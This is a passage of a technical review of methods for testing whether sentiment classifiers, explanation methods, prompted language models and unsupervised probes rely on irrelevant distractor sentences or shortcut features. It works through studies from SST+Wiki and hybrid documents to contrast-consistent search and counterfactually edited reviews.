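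With the average penalty, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 did not reduce the review's attention mass (0.018% and 0.019%), but accuracy fell from 90.7% to 85.4%. Both accuracies are far above chance, so the reimplementation still supports the claim that BERT uses a review to which its last layer gives almost no attention. It casts doubt only on the claim that hiding the attention does not reduce accuracy.

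The two teams disagree about why the smaller models lose accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues guessed that these models have too few parameters to stay accurate while reducing their attention. Habacker and colleagues tested this by widening the word vectors. At λ = 1, the embedding model scored 51.8% with 128 numbers per word, 51.0% with 256 and 51.8% with 512. The BiLSTM scored 64.9%, 62.1% and 57.3% at the same sizes, so if anything the wider versions did worse.

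Habacker and colleagues blame the decision to penalise every word of the review. In the other tasks, they argue, the model can use words outside the penalised set that carry similar information, such as a first name in place of a pronoun, but the Wikipedia sentence contains no such substitutes.

This explains the occupation task well, because models score over 93% there without any gender words, but it doesn't explain the gender task. With pronouns removed, the embedding model scored 66.8% in the original experiment and 71.0% in the reproduction. With pronouns present but penalised, it scored over 99% in both. Substitutes can't account for that gap, so the model must still have been using the pronouns. BERT's result on SST+Wiki also counts against this explanation, because BERT keeps its accuracy there despite having no substitute for the review.

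The routes available to each model fit the results better than either proposal does. BERT can collect the review's sentiment in its unpenalised layers, and the BiLSTM can carry some of it forward, but the embedding model would have to lengthen the vectors of thousands of words. Wider vectors add parameters but no route. This account could be tested by giving the embedding model an extra layer that mixes words before attention. If the account is right, the model's accuracy at λ = 1 should rise above chance.

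Penalising only the most opinionated review words, as the reproducers suggest, would probably let the weaker models keep more of their accuracy. But the remaining words would still carry some sentiment, so a good score would no longer prove that the model used the penalised ones.

### Hybrid documents

Two years before SST+Wiki, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tested a range of explanation methods on joined pieces of text in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. They split a dataset's test documents into sentences, shuffled the sentences, and joined ten at a time into a hybrid document. Each sentence kept the label of its original document. A model then classified the hybrid document, and an explanation method scored every word for its relevance to the predicted label.

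The method scores a hit if the word it ranks highest comes from a document with the predicted label. Suppose a hybrid contains "The pork was tender" from a positive restaurant review and "Nobody answered the phone" from a negative one, and the model predicts "positive". The method scores a hit if its top word is "tender" and a miss if it is "phone". Its score is the number of hits divided by the number of possible hits. The researchers left out hybrids whose predicted label belonged to none of the ten sentences. This affected fewer than 0.1% of the hybrids made from Yelp reviews, but 14% to 20% of those made from newsgroup posts on 20 topics.

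The table shows the lowest and highest scores over five kinds of neural network, all older than BERT.

| Method | How it scores a word | Yelp reviews | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Picks any word | 66–70% | 19–22% |
| Gradient length | Measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word's vector | 61–70% | 25–79% |
| Omission | Deletes the word and records the change in output | 61–87% | 54–82% |
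| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Divides the output among the words, working backwards through the layers | 84–92% | 79–89% |
| LIMSSE | Runs the model on 3,000 short pieces of the text and fits a simple model to the outputs | 91–94% | 83–89% |

Choosing a word at random scores well on the Yelp reviews because there are only two labels and the model tends to predict the one with more sentences. If both labels were equally common and the model always did this, a random word would be a hit 62% of the time. A score of 70% is therefore poor on Yelp but respectable on the newsgroups.

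Poerner and colleagues think gradient length does badly because it can't distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it. A distractor-sentence test might miss this fault. A neutral distractor contains no opposing evidence, so a method that only finds opinionated words will pick one from the review and pass. In a hybrid document, the same method can easily pick an opinionated word from the wrong sentence.

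However, the hybrid test assumes that each sentence carries the sentiment of the review it came from. A sentence from a positive review may be neutral or even negative, and a method that correctly ignores it can then lose a hit. The researchers acknowledge this and trust the scores more for comparing methods than as absolute figures. In SST+Wiki, by contrast, only one of the two sentences is relevant to the label.

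Poerner and colleagues also explain why human judgement is a poor substitute for a known location. The surname Kolstad occurs 13 times in their newsgroup data, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A model can learn to associate the name with electronics, so an explanation that highlights it may be right about the model, even though the person who marked the relevant words in one such post left the name out.

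They did not test attention weights, because these exist only in models built to compute them.

### Planted tokens with a confirmed effect

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) criticises tests that assume where the important words are. The researchers instead planted important words and confirmed that the model used them. They added artificial tokens to sentences from the binary Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and these tokens determined the label regardless of what the sentence said. In the simplest version, one token meant "negative" and another "positive". In a harder version, the order of the two tokens determined the label. Adding these examples made the training data 20% larger.

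Models trained on this data were at least 99.7% accurate on a test set in which every example had planted tokens, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The argument is the same as for a distractor-sentence test, except that the informative part is one or two tokens and the review text is uninformative, so an explanation method should rank the planted tokens first.

For BERT, gradient length found the planted tokens at least 99% of the time on the treebank data. Multiplying the gradient by the word's vector, a common alternative, found only 29% of the single tokens and 31% of the ordered pairs. For a BiLSTM, the alternative did better, finding 100% of the single tokens and 92% of the ordered pairs, while gradient length found 95% and 51%.

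A method that works on one kind of model can therefore fail on another. Gradient length was also weak on the older networks in the hybrid test, so the two studies' results are consistent where they overlap. Gradient length's near-perfect score on BERT doesn't prove that it can separate evidence for a label from evidence against it, because nothing in the text of the single-token version competes with the planted token. The results also come from one training run per model.

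### Work from 2025 and 2026

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, extended this kind of test to generative language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They gave a model a question and two passages with different false answers. One passage might place the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara and the other in Calgary. If the model answers "Ankara", it has used the first passage. The researchers then measured how well the five highest importance scores in each passage predicted which passage the model had used.

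The best method removed 24.9% of the uncertainty about the passage, and deleting words one at a time removed 17.9%. Ordinary attention weights and integrated gradients, a popular refinement of the gradient methods, did worse. The researchers report that these two score high on standard faithfulness tests, which measure how much the answer changes when the top-ranked words are deleted, so a high score on those tests evidently doesn't ensure that a method can identify the right passage.

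The best method, MechLight, also displays attention weights. The ordinary attention method takes one head from the last layer, while MechLight searches all layers for the head that contributes most to the model choosing its answer over the alternative. Attention weights may therefore be more useful when there is separate evidence that the head affects the answer. Sun and colleagues tested MechLight only on questions whose answers appear in the text. Sentiment labels usually don't appear in the review, so MechLight may work less well on reviews.

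All four methods were biased by position in long texts. The two attention methods favoured the earlier passage and the other two favoured the later one, even after the researchers swapped the passages. They caution that some of the bias may come from the models themselves, which may use text differently depending on its position.

*EXCISE* (2026) reports a similar problem with attention. Its method looks for a distracting sentence in a medical question and blocks it. Moving the distractor to the middle or start of the case description changed the method's results by at most 3.2 points, but by up to 13.4 points when the method used averaged attention instead of its own importance scores.

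The same study shows that a sentence can be important without being distracting. Blocking the highest-scoring sentence in every question lowered accuracy by 7.9 to 10.2 points on questions without a distractor, because that sentence was often a key clinical finding.

An explanation method can also score poorly because the test is faulty. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes a control for this. It takes treebank sentences that contain exactly one word from a list of sentiment words and pairs each with a copy that omits only that word. Deleting a positive word should make the model's output less positive. The sentences are chosen so that this word matters, so if the test can't detect its importance, a low score for an explanation method isn't evidence against the method.

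### Running the check on a new explanation method

The review's location helps check an explanation only if the model first passes the basic test. The tester can then apply the hit rule from the hybrid documents, counting a hit whenever the explanation's highest-scoring token is in the review. The explanation's hit rate should be higher than that of a randomly chosen token, which equals the review's share of the tokens.

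The review always comes first in SST+Wiki, so a method that always picks the first word would score 100%. Putting the distractor first in half the inputs removes this advantage. Reporting the two halves separately also reveals position biases like those Sun and colleagues found.

The distractor changes the model's answer on some inputs, and an explanation that points to it may then be correct, even though it counts as a miss. Running the model on the full input, the review alone and the distractor alone helps to separate these misses from real errors. Suppose the model answers "negative" to the full input about the jokes and the lake, "negative" to the review alone and "positive" to the lake sentence alone. The review is enough to produce the answer, and removing it changes the answer, so an explanation of "negative" should point to the review.

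On SST+Wiki, if a model is 90% accurate on full inputs, then for at least about 40% of inputs its answer from the distractor alone differs from its answer on the full input. For most of these, its answer from the review alone should match its answer on the full input, which leaves hundreds of usable items. The hit rate on these items measures the explanation method more fairly than the hit rate on all inputs.

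## Testing prompted language models and probes

A prompted language model gets its task from an instruction rather than from training on labelled reviews, so it hasn't learned that the Wikipedia sentence always comes second. The prompt has to make clear which text to judge. The model can also answer "mixed" or decline to answer, which a two-label classifier can't do.

The distractor-only score is less useful for prompted models. If a careless script gave longer distractors to the positive reviews, a classifier trained on the distractors could learn the pattern, but a prompted model is never given the labels it would need to do so. A chance score from a prompted model is therefore weak evidence that the data has no leak, and the tester still needs the trained classifier to check for one. The prompted model's score does show which label it tends to choose when the text contains no opinion,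 and it can reveal that a script has left parts of the reviews in place.

### Wording the question

The prompt should ask about the film rather than the text as a whole. The correct answer to "Does this text express a positive or a negative opinion of the film?" is the same with and without the distractor.

The tester could also put the review between markers and tell the model to ignore everything outside them. This tests whether the model follows the markers, and is probably an easier test. It suits applications where the start and end of the review can be marked, but not ones that feed in whole web pages.

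How a prompt describes the extra text can also matter. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Irrelevant text usually changed more answers when the prompt presented it as possibly related to the image than when the prompt did not.

Each request should contain only one input. In *NEPSEE* (2026), a test of sentiment in Nepali, four models labelled one sentence per request, but Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 40 to 60 at a time. Claude still had the highest score of the five on three labels, so the batches can't have done it much harm. In a distractor test, though, the other sentences in a batch, which often express opinions, would be distractors that the tester didn't choose.

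### Scoring refusals and "mixed"

*NEPSEE* counts a "don't know" or a missing answer as an error. These made up 0.6% to 3.3% of the answers, depending on the model. The rule makes sense for review-only and full inputs, which have a right answer.

On distractor-only inputs, "there is no opinion here" is the best possible answer, and counting it as an error makes the comparison with chance misleading. Suppose a model declines to pick a label on 700 of 1,000 distractor-only inputs and guesses on the other 300, getting 150 right. Its accuracy is 15%, which could be mistaken for evidence that the distractors predict the opposite label. Giving half a point for each refusal or scoring only the 300 guesses both yield 50%. Half points are better because they keep every input in the calculation. The tester should also report the refusal rate.

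If a model labels a review "negative" on its own but "mixed" when a distractor sentence about a lake is added, the distractor has probably changed its answer. This change counts towards the flip rate, and "mixed" is an error on the full input. Forcing a choice between two labels would hide such changes, so if "mixed" answers are common, the test is worth running both with and without the forced choice.

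### Why one prompt is not enough

*Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compares prompting methods on the binary Stanford Sentiment Treebank. A GPT model scored 85% with one method and 93% with another, and a Gemini model scored 85% and 95%. These differences are larger than many of the drops a tester hopes to detect. Adding "ignore irrelevant sentences" only to the prompts for full inputs would therefore make the drop meaningless.

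With the basic prompt, the Gemini model recognised 99% of the negative reviews but only 72% of the positive ones. A distractor that pushed this model towards "positive" might well raise its accuracy. Another prompt might remove the imbalance, and the same distractor might then lower accuracy.

### A protocol for prompted models

1. Write at least three versions of the question before looking at any results. Use each version unchanged for all three inputs.
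2. Ask each version with the labels in both orders, "positive or negative" and "negative or positive".
3. Send each input in a new conversation, without worked examples. Examples that contain distractors would teach the model to skip them.
4. Run the review-only inputs twice, to measure how often answers change with no distractor at all.
5. Run the full inputs, with the distractor before the review in a random half and after it in the rest.
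6. Run the distractor-only inputs, with half a point for each refusal.
7. Report the three accuracies, the drop, the flip rate and the refusal rate for each version of the question, and not just their averages.

For the treebank's 1,821 test reviews, this takes 43,704 requests, because each review has three versions and each version is run four times in each of two label orders. A random sample of 500 reviews would need 12,000. The model's settings, including how much reasoning it may do before answering, should be the same throughout.

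The treebank has been online since 2013, so a language model may have seen its reviews and labels during training. Memorised labels could raise accuracy on both review-only and full inputs and hide a drop between them, because the model can recall a label without interpreting the review. Newly written reviews avoid this problem.

### Separating distraction from random variation

Many models answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, worked out how to subtract this variation. They put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. For each question they collected 20 answers without the added text and 20 with it, two for each of ten different texts.

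The average accuracy of the best model, GPT-5.5, changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark. The researchers also calculated the change for each question and averaged the absolute values. This "instability" was up to 4.9 points for GPT-5.5 and up to 13.6 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose average accuracy rose by 8.5 points on the benchmark where its instability was highest.

Averaging absolute changes produces a positive number even when the added text has no effect. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly under both conditions, its accuracy will differ by about 13 percentage points on average between two sets of 20 answers. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by resampling the answers given without added text and treating some of them as if they came from the other condition. They then subtracted the noise to get the figures above.

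The affected questions differed from model to model. On one benchmark, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. A tester therefore can't assume that the reviews that cause problems for a cheap model will also cause problems for an expensive one.

### Recent studies of irrelevant text

Recent sentiment studies indicate what a model might score on reviews without distractors. In *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 labelled 93.6% of short financial texts correctly, choosing among three labels, including "neutral". Neither that study nor *NEPSEE* used distractors. Zhang and colleagues and the four studies below added text to the prompt but tested other tasks, so their percentages don't estimate how much distractors would lower scores on movie reviews.

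#### What happens inside the model

The study by Kukreja and colleagues measures the effect before it reaches the answer. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. For the prompt "The capital of Germany is", the researchers recorded how much different opening sentences changed the score of "Berlin":

| Sentence in front | Change in the score of "Berlin" |
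|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

A drop of 1.1 in the score for "Berlin" cuts its odds to a third, relative to any token whose score stays the same. The longer sentence about computers lowered the score for "Berlin" almost as much as the false statement about Munich did, although it doesn't suggest another city.

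Kukreja and colleagues traced part of this loss to a few attention heads, which shifted some of their attention from the question to the irrelevant sentence. The heads then raised the scores of words connected with computers, but this did little to lower the score of "Berlin" directly. That score fell mainly because the heads contributed less from the question.

Blocking about ten attention heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the distractor restored 56.9% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks in mathematics and question answering. Blocking twenty heads restored only 30.5%, because some of the additional heads also carry useful information. Copying in the model's internal state from a run without the distractor restored 97.6%, but this requires already having the clean input.

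The models were open base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, and most had 7 to 8 billion parameters. In a two-label sentiment test, the answer depends on the gap between the scores of "positive" and "negative". A distractor that lowers both scores equally leaves the gap unchanged, so the loss for "Berlin" may not carry over to sentiment tests. With an open model, a tester can record the gap for each review and see shifts too small to change the answer.

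#### Random documents and old conversations

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added text to the questions of 11 datasets on document search, reasoning, alignment and tool use. The text was a random document, a random chat history, or a "hard negative", which a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The average score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with chat histories and 48.0 with hard negatives.

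The paper's headline result is a drop of up to 80%. That is the relative loss for a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose average score fell from 32.4 to 6.3. The averages are harmonic means, which a single very low score can pull down, and this model scored 0.8 on one tool-use dataset. The ordinary mean of the same 11 scores fell from 48.5 to 26.8, or 45%. That is still a large loss, but hard negatives caused it, and they are much closer to misleading text than to an unrelated sentence about a lake.

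Lee and colleagues also write that "mere random distractors" are enough to misalign a model, and cite a fall from 94.0% to 60.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions about social bias. In their results, however, the model scored 60.5% with hard negatives, 90.0% with random documents, and 84.0% with random chats.

Lee and colleagues found that accuracy in noisy prompts declined as the models' reasoning grew longer, which seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that allowing more reasoning partly reduced instability. The distractors may explain the difference, since a model has more to reason about in a hard negative than in made-up words. Longer reasoning may also be a sign of a harder question. Running a sentiment test at two reasoning settings would show whether more reasoning helps or hurts on that task.

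#### Pleasant and unpleasant distractors

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) uses distractors that have sentiment but no bearing on the question. The researchers collected 30 short stories and 30 images, each set split equally into positive, neutral and negative. A negative story might describe a foul smell. They put the stories before moral choices, such as whether to help a hit-and-run victim, and also ran every choice on its own.

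When one option was clearly right, negative stories lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose it by 30 points on average. Most of this drop did not come from the unpleasant content, because negative stories lowered the probability by at most about 9 points more than neutral ones did in any model. Neutral stories must therefore have lowered the Llama model's probability by about 20 points.

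By contrast, when models judged other people's behaviour, the content of the stories changed their answers. Negative stories raised Gemma-3-4B's probability of answering "It's wrong" by 48 points compared with no story and by 53 compared with a neutral one, because neutral stories slightly lowered it. Separating the effect of a story's content from the effect of adding any story requires both controls, so a sentiment test that adds opinionated sentences should also include a version with no added sentence and one with a neutral sentence.

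Shaw and colleagues presented each moral choice with the options in both orders and averaged the probabilities. They also added up the probabilities of different spellings of an answer, such as "A" with and without a space before it. Both steps can be used without changes in a sentiment test where the answers are "positive" and "negative".

#### Flips as a warning of errors

Jawad and Caragea (2026) use distractors in *CaliDist* to estimate how far to trust a model's answer. They tested six models on seven classification tasks, including paraphrase detection and topic labelling but not sentiment. After a model answers, they ask it again with a distractor for each label it did not choose, such as "Wikipedia claims the answer is" followed by that label. The more often the model switches its answer, and the more its confidence moves, the further they lower the confidence assigned to the original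 answer.

The correction reduced the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy from 23% to 7%. It helped much less when two commercial models had to state their confidence in words. For GPT-4o mini, the gap was 11.9% before the correction and between 10.9% and 12.2% after it, depending on the type of distractor.

These distractors argue for a wrong answer, so they measure resistance to pressure. Still, the questions on which a model often switched its answer were also ones it tended to get wrong without a distractor. This finding is worth checking with neutral distractors. If it also holds for reviews, the flip rate could show which of the model's labels are doubtful in unlabelled data.

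### Rewriting the input first

*System 2 Attention (Is Something You Might Need Too)* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023) was an early proposal to have the model remove distracting text from its own input. Given a question with irrelevant or biased text, LLaMA-2-70B-chat first rewrote the input without that text, then answered in a second step from the rewritten version alone.

One method has the model rewrite the prompt to remove distracting text, then answer from the rewritten version. On 200 trivia prompts in which the user suggested or rejected an answer, this raised accuracy from 62.8% to 80.3%, close to the 82.0% the model reached without the user's remarks. On mathematics problems with an irrelevant sentence on the same topic, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 61.3%. If the model deletes information it needs, it can't recover it in the second step. A variant addresses this by keeping the original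 text beside the rewritten one, but the distractor then remains in the prompt.

Their prompt for trivia questions asks for the part of the text that is "unbiased and not their opinion". Applied to a movie review, it would delete the review, which is opinion, and keep the distractor sentence about the lake. Their mathematics prompt asks for relevant text, so it is the better one to adapt. Because the tester has stored the review separately, a script can check whether the rewritten text still contains it.

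Later, however, Lee and colleagues found that better prompts and managing the context did not make models robust. For one small model, Qwen3-4B, prompting lowered the average score by 2.7% with random documents and 6.2% with random chats, and raised it by 2.0% with hard negatives. Rewarding the model during training for finding the helpful information worked better. Blocking selected attention heads, as Kukreja and colleagues did, requires access to the model's internals but no training.

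### Probes and contrast-consistent search

The tests described so far evaluate a model by its answers. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input, which are the numbers the model computes internally while processing a text. A tester can train a probe on labelled reviews to predict sentiment. Some researchers want probes that need no labels, to find out what a model represents as true even when people don't know the answer.

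Collin Burns and colleagues introduced the best-known method, contrast-consistent search, in 2022. On movie reviews it works like this:

1. Turn each review into two prompts, one that ends by calling its sentiment "positive" and one that ends by calling it "negative".
2. Run the model on both and record the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "positive" prompts from each of them, do the same for the "negative" prompts, and rescale both groups. This is meant to remove the difference that comes only from the final word.
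4. Train a probe that gives each prompt a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "positive" version and p⁻ for the "negative" one. The training minimises (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².
5. Label the review by the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

The first term of the sum is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term is small when at least one of them is near zero, which prevents the probe from assigning 50% to everything. Because neither term involves sentiment, the method doesn't determine which of its two groups is positive, so researchers choose the assignment that better matches the labels at the end.

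### Banana and Shed

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that many other features satisfy the formula equally well. They took IMDb movie reviews and added one word to the end of both prompts for each review: "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. A probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 whenever the word is "Banana", and the reverse whenever it is "Shed". Both terms would then be zero, so the probe would get a perfect score without using the reviews.

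This proves that such a solution exists, but training might not find it. To see what training finds, the researchers ran the method 50 times on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with different random starting values. They also tried two standard ways of grouping data without labels, principal component analysis and k-means.

All three methods predicted sentiment well without the added words, but accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% when the words were added. The researchers then scored the same predictions against the added word. Principal component analysis and k-means scored high. Contrast-consistent search gave mixed results, but many of its 50 probes predicted the word with 100% accuracy.

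The score against the word shows that many of the probes had learned to predict it perfectly. The model still held information about sentiment, since a probe trained with labels could find it. The sentiment score alone would have suggested that the model had lost this information, or that the probes had learned nothing.

A probe's accuracy on the distractor word limits its accuracy on sentiment, and vice versa. If "Banana" stands for "positive" and "Shed" for "negative", the randomly chosen words match the review's label on half the items. On the other half, every prediction agrees with exactly one of the two. The two accuracies therefore can't add up to more than 150%, and a probe that is 100% accurate on the word must score 50% on sentiment.

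| Accuracy on sentiment | Accuracy on the word | What the probe follows |
|---|---|---|
| High | About 50% | The review's sentiment |
| About 50% | High | The added word |
| About 75% | About 75% | A combination of the two |
| About 50% | About 50% | Another feature, or nothing useful |

A probe's direction is arbitrary, so a score of 0% on the word is as informative as 100%, and the tester has to allow for this in each column.

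### A partial repair

A method based on the difference between the two prompts in a pair can pick up the added word even though both prompts end in it. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, attribute this to the way features combine, since the effect of changing "negative" to "positive" can depend on the added word. For example, if the change shifts some activation by 3 units when "Banana" follows and by 1 unit when "Shed" follows, the average shift is 2. Subtracting that average from each pair's difference leaves +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", which separates the words perfectly.

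Their remedy is to sort the pairs into clusters with similar activations and subtract the averages within each cluster. If the clusters correspond to the added words, the example leaves 0 in both. They repeated the random-word experiment on IMDb reviews with Mistral-7B and obtained these accuracies on sentiment:

| Method | Usual averages | Averages within clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search | 53% | 77% |
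| Principal component analysis | 51% | 81% |

A probe trained with labels scored 94%, so the repair recovers much of the lost accuracy but not all.

In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues inserted a character named Alice who called each review positive or negative at random, and the probes learned to predict her opinion. With Mistral-7B, Laurito and colleagues found that contrast-consistent search scored only 56% on sentiment, yet few of its probes predicted Alice's opinion. Most detected neither the sentiment nor her opinion, which the sentiment score alone could not have shown. Using averages within clusters raised the sentiment score to 77%.

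This fix has not eliminated the problem. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B, though not on sentiment. The researchers took pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, added an irrelevant feature to one solution in each pair at random, and tested whether the methods could identify the correct solutions. When the feature was a character in the prompt agreeing with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 points. Most lost less than 5 points when it was extra punctuation, and less than 2 when it was a change of tense. The researchers suspect that the features the model represents most strongly reduce performance the most. They also tried averages within clusters on some of their data and saw no reason to change their conclusions.

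*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that are consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. It did no better than guessing when the "better" poem in each pair was defined as the one that mentioned the sun. A method without labels has no information about which criterion the researchers chose.

To run the same check with ordinary distractors, the tester can use two fixed sentences, such as one about Vättern and one about the Danube, and assign each at random to half the positive and half the negative reviews. Thousands of different Wikipedia sentences wouldn't divide neatly into two groups to score against. The tester trains the probe on the full inputs and scores its predictions on other reviews twice, once against the sentiment and once against which sentence was added. A second probe, trained with labels, shows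 whether the activations contain the sentiment at all.

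## What a passed test leaves unchecked inside the review

A classifier can pass a distractor-sentence test without detecting sentiment. Suppose a test set has 1,000 movie reviews, half of them positive. Two hundred of the reviews name a director whom most critics admire, and 160 of those are positive. The classifier answers "positive" whenever it finds one of these directors' names and "negative" otherwise. It correctly labels the 160 positive reviews that name one of the directors and the 460 negative reviews that name none of them, so its accuracy is 62%.

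If a classifier judges reviews only by directors' names, adding sentences about lakes and rivers doesn't change its answers, so the accuracy drop and the flip rate are both zero. Given only the distractors, it always answers "negative" and scores 50%. Only its modest accuracy might make a tester suspicious, and a real classifier could raise that by combining many such cues. One that took "Spielberg" as a sign of praise was otherwise an ordinary sentiment model.

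A score above chance on full inputs shows that the model's answers depend on the review, but they may depend on words in it that express no opinion, such as a director's name. To check for this, the tester has to edit the review itself.

### Reversing the opinion and keeping the rest

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to rewrite IMDb movie reviews so that the opposite label applied. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. They swapped adjectives, put praise in sarcastic quotation marks or turned 3 stars out of 10 into 8, and mostly left the plot, cast and genre alone. The result was 2,440 pairs, 488 of them for testing.

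A classifier that uses only the unedited words gives both versions the same answer, so it is right on exactly one of them. The director classifier would score 62% on the original reviews and 38% on the revised ones. For any classifier, the share of pairs in which both answers are right is at least the sum of the two accuracies minus 100%.

The table shows accuracy in percent on original and revised test reviews. The linear model adds up a weight for each word.

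| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, revised | BiLSTM, original | BiLSTM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both sets | 83.7 | 87.3 | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

Trained on the 1,707 original reviews, the linear model must have classified both versions correctly in at least 31% of pairs, and BERT in at least 69.6%. The linear model had learned to treat "romantic" as a positive sign and "horror" as a negative one. Training on both versions of the reviews breaks the link between these words and sentiment, because the same word appears in both versions of a review with opposite labels.

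Part of the fall on revised reviews may instead come from the classifier's unfamiliarity with the workers' wording. BERT could tell revised reviews from original ones 77.3% of the time, so that wording was recognisable. Models trained on revised reviews also failed to handle original ones, which fits either explanation.

A classifier can also pass this check by counting opinion words. If an editor turns "The jokes are stale and the ending is a cheat" into "The jokes are fresh and the ending is a delight," such a classifier will label both versions correctly. The words the workers inserted most often when they made negative reviews positive included "great", "best" and "amazing".

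The kind of edit matters too. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) trained models on pairs that differed by only one kind of edit. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model trained on pairs in which people had inserted words scored 79.3% on new insertions but 55.0% on edits to negation, compared with 69.3% on the negation edits for a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples. Joshi and He explain that the first model learns to ignore valid evidence that the editors happened not to change. Likewise, a classifier that handles swapped adjectives may not handle sarcasm.

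Language models can now write the edits themselves. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama and Qwen models. Each model labeled movie reviews, edited each review to reverse its own label, and then labeled the edited text. With the basic prompt, the edit changed the label in 3% of cases for the smallest Llama model and 94% for the largest Qwen model.

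A changed label doesn't show that the model edited the opinion, because replacing one name would change the director classifier's answer. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how many of the edits fell inside passages that people had marked as evidence for the label, and found that 54% of the largest Qwen model's edits did. When they asked the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to list the decisive words first, the share of its edits inside marked passages rose from 43% to 60%, but the share that changed its label fell from 92% to 82%. Its edits looked more sensible to people but were less reliable evidence of what determined its answers.

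### Removing a suspected shortcut and keeping the opinion

The opposite approach is to change a suspected shortcut, keep the sentiment, and see whether the prediction changes. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) use two probabilities to explain when this works. The probability of necessity is how likely the correct label is to change if someone replaces a feature. The probability of sufficiency is how likely the feature is to produce that label when someone adds it to a text with a different label.

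A director's name normally scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so a good classifier's prediction should stay the same when the name changes. The word "not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. Removing it often reverses the correct label, so a changed prediction doesn't indicate a fault. To test whether a classifier relies too heavily on "not", the tester needs texts that all contain the word but have different labels.

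The result then depends on what else is in those texts. Joshi and colleagues show this with another feature, word overlap, which inference models tend to treat as a sign that one sentence follows from the other. On pairs that shared many words but where the second sentence did not follow from the first, RoBERTa scored 56.2% on one specially built test set and 93.6% on similar pairs from ordinary data. The special set also required it to handle grammatical constructions rare in its training data, such as certain passives.

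Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for shortcuts:

1. GPT-4o reads unlabelled examples and proposes patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether a text contains the pattern.
2. A statistical filter keeps patterns that go with one label in two separate parts of the data.
3. A further screen keeps a pattern only if the classifier predicts that label unusually often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
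4. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model checks the label.
5. The researchers measure how much the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. They count the pattern as used if the average fall is more than 3 percentage points and statistically significant.

On IMDb, the filter selected ten patterns, all based on sentiment words. One matches reviews that contain "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful", 82% of which are positive. The researchers could test eight patterns on BERT. The mean effect was 0.67 percentage points, and none of the eight counted as used by BERT. On the binary treebank, the mean effect over five patterns was 0.26 points. Both results come from a single training run.

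The experiment doesn't show that BERT ignores words like "superb". The rewritten review had to stay positive, so it still contained some form of praise, and IMDb reviews average 231 tokens, so there was room for plenty of other evidence. Even a model that only counts words might barely react to such a rewrite if it had a large vocabulary. Ravuru and Srivastava also tried erasing the information about these patterns from BERT's internal representation, and accuracy on IMDb fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. BERT probably uses what the words express without depending on any one group of them.

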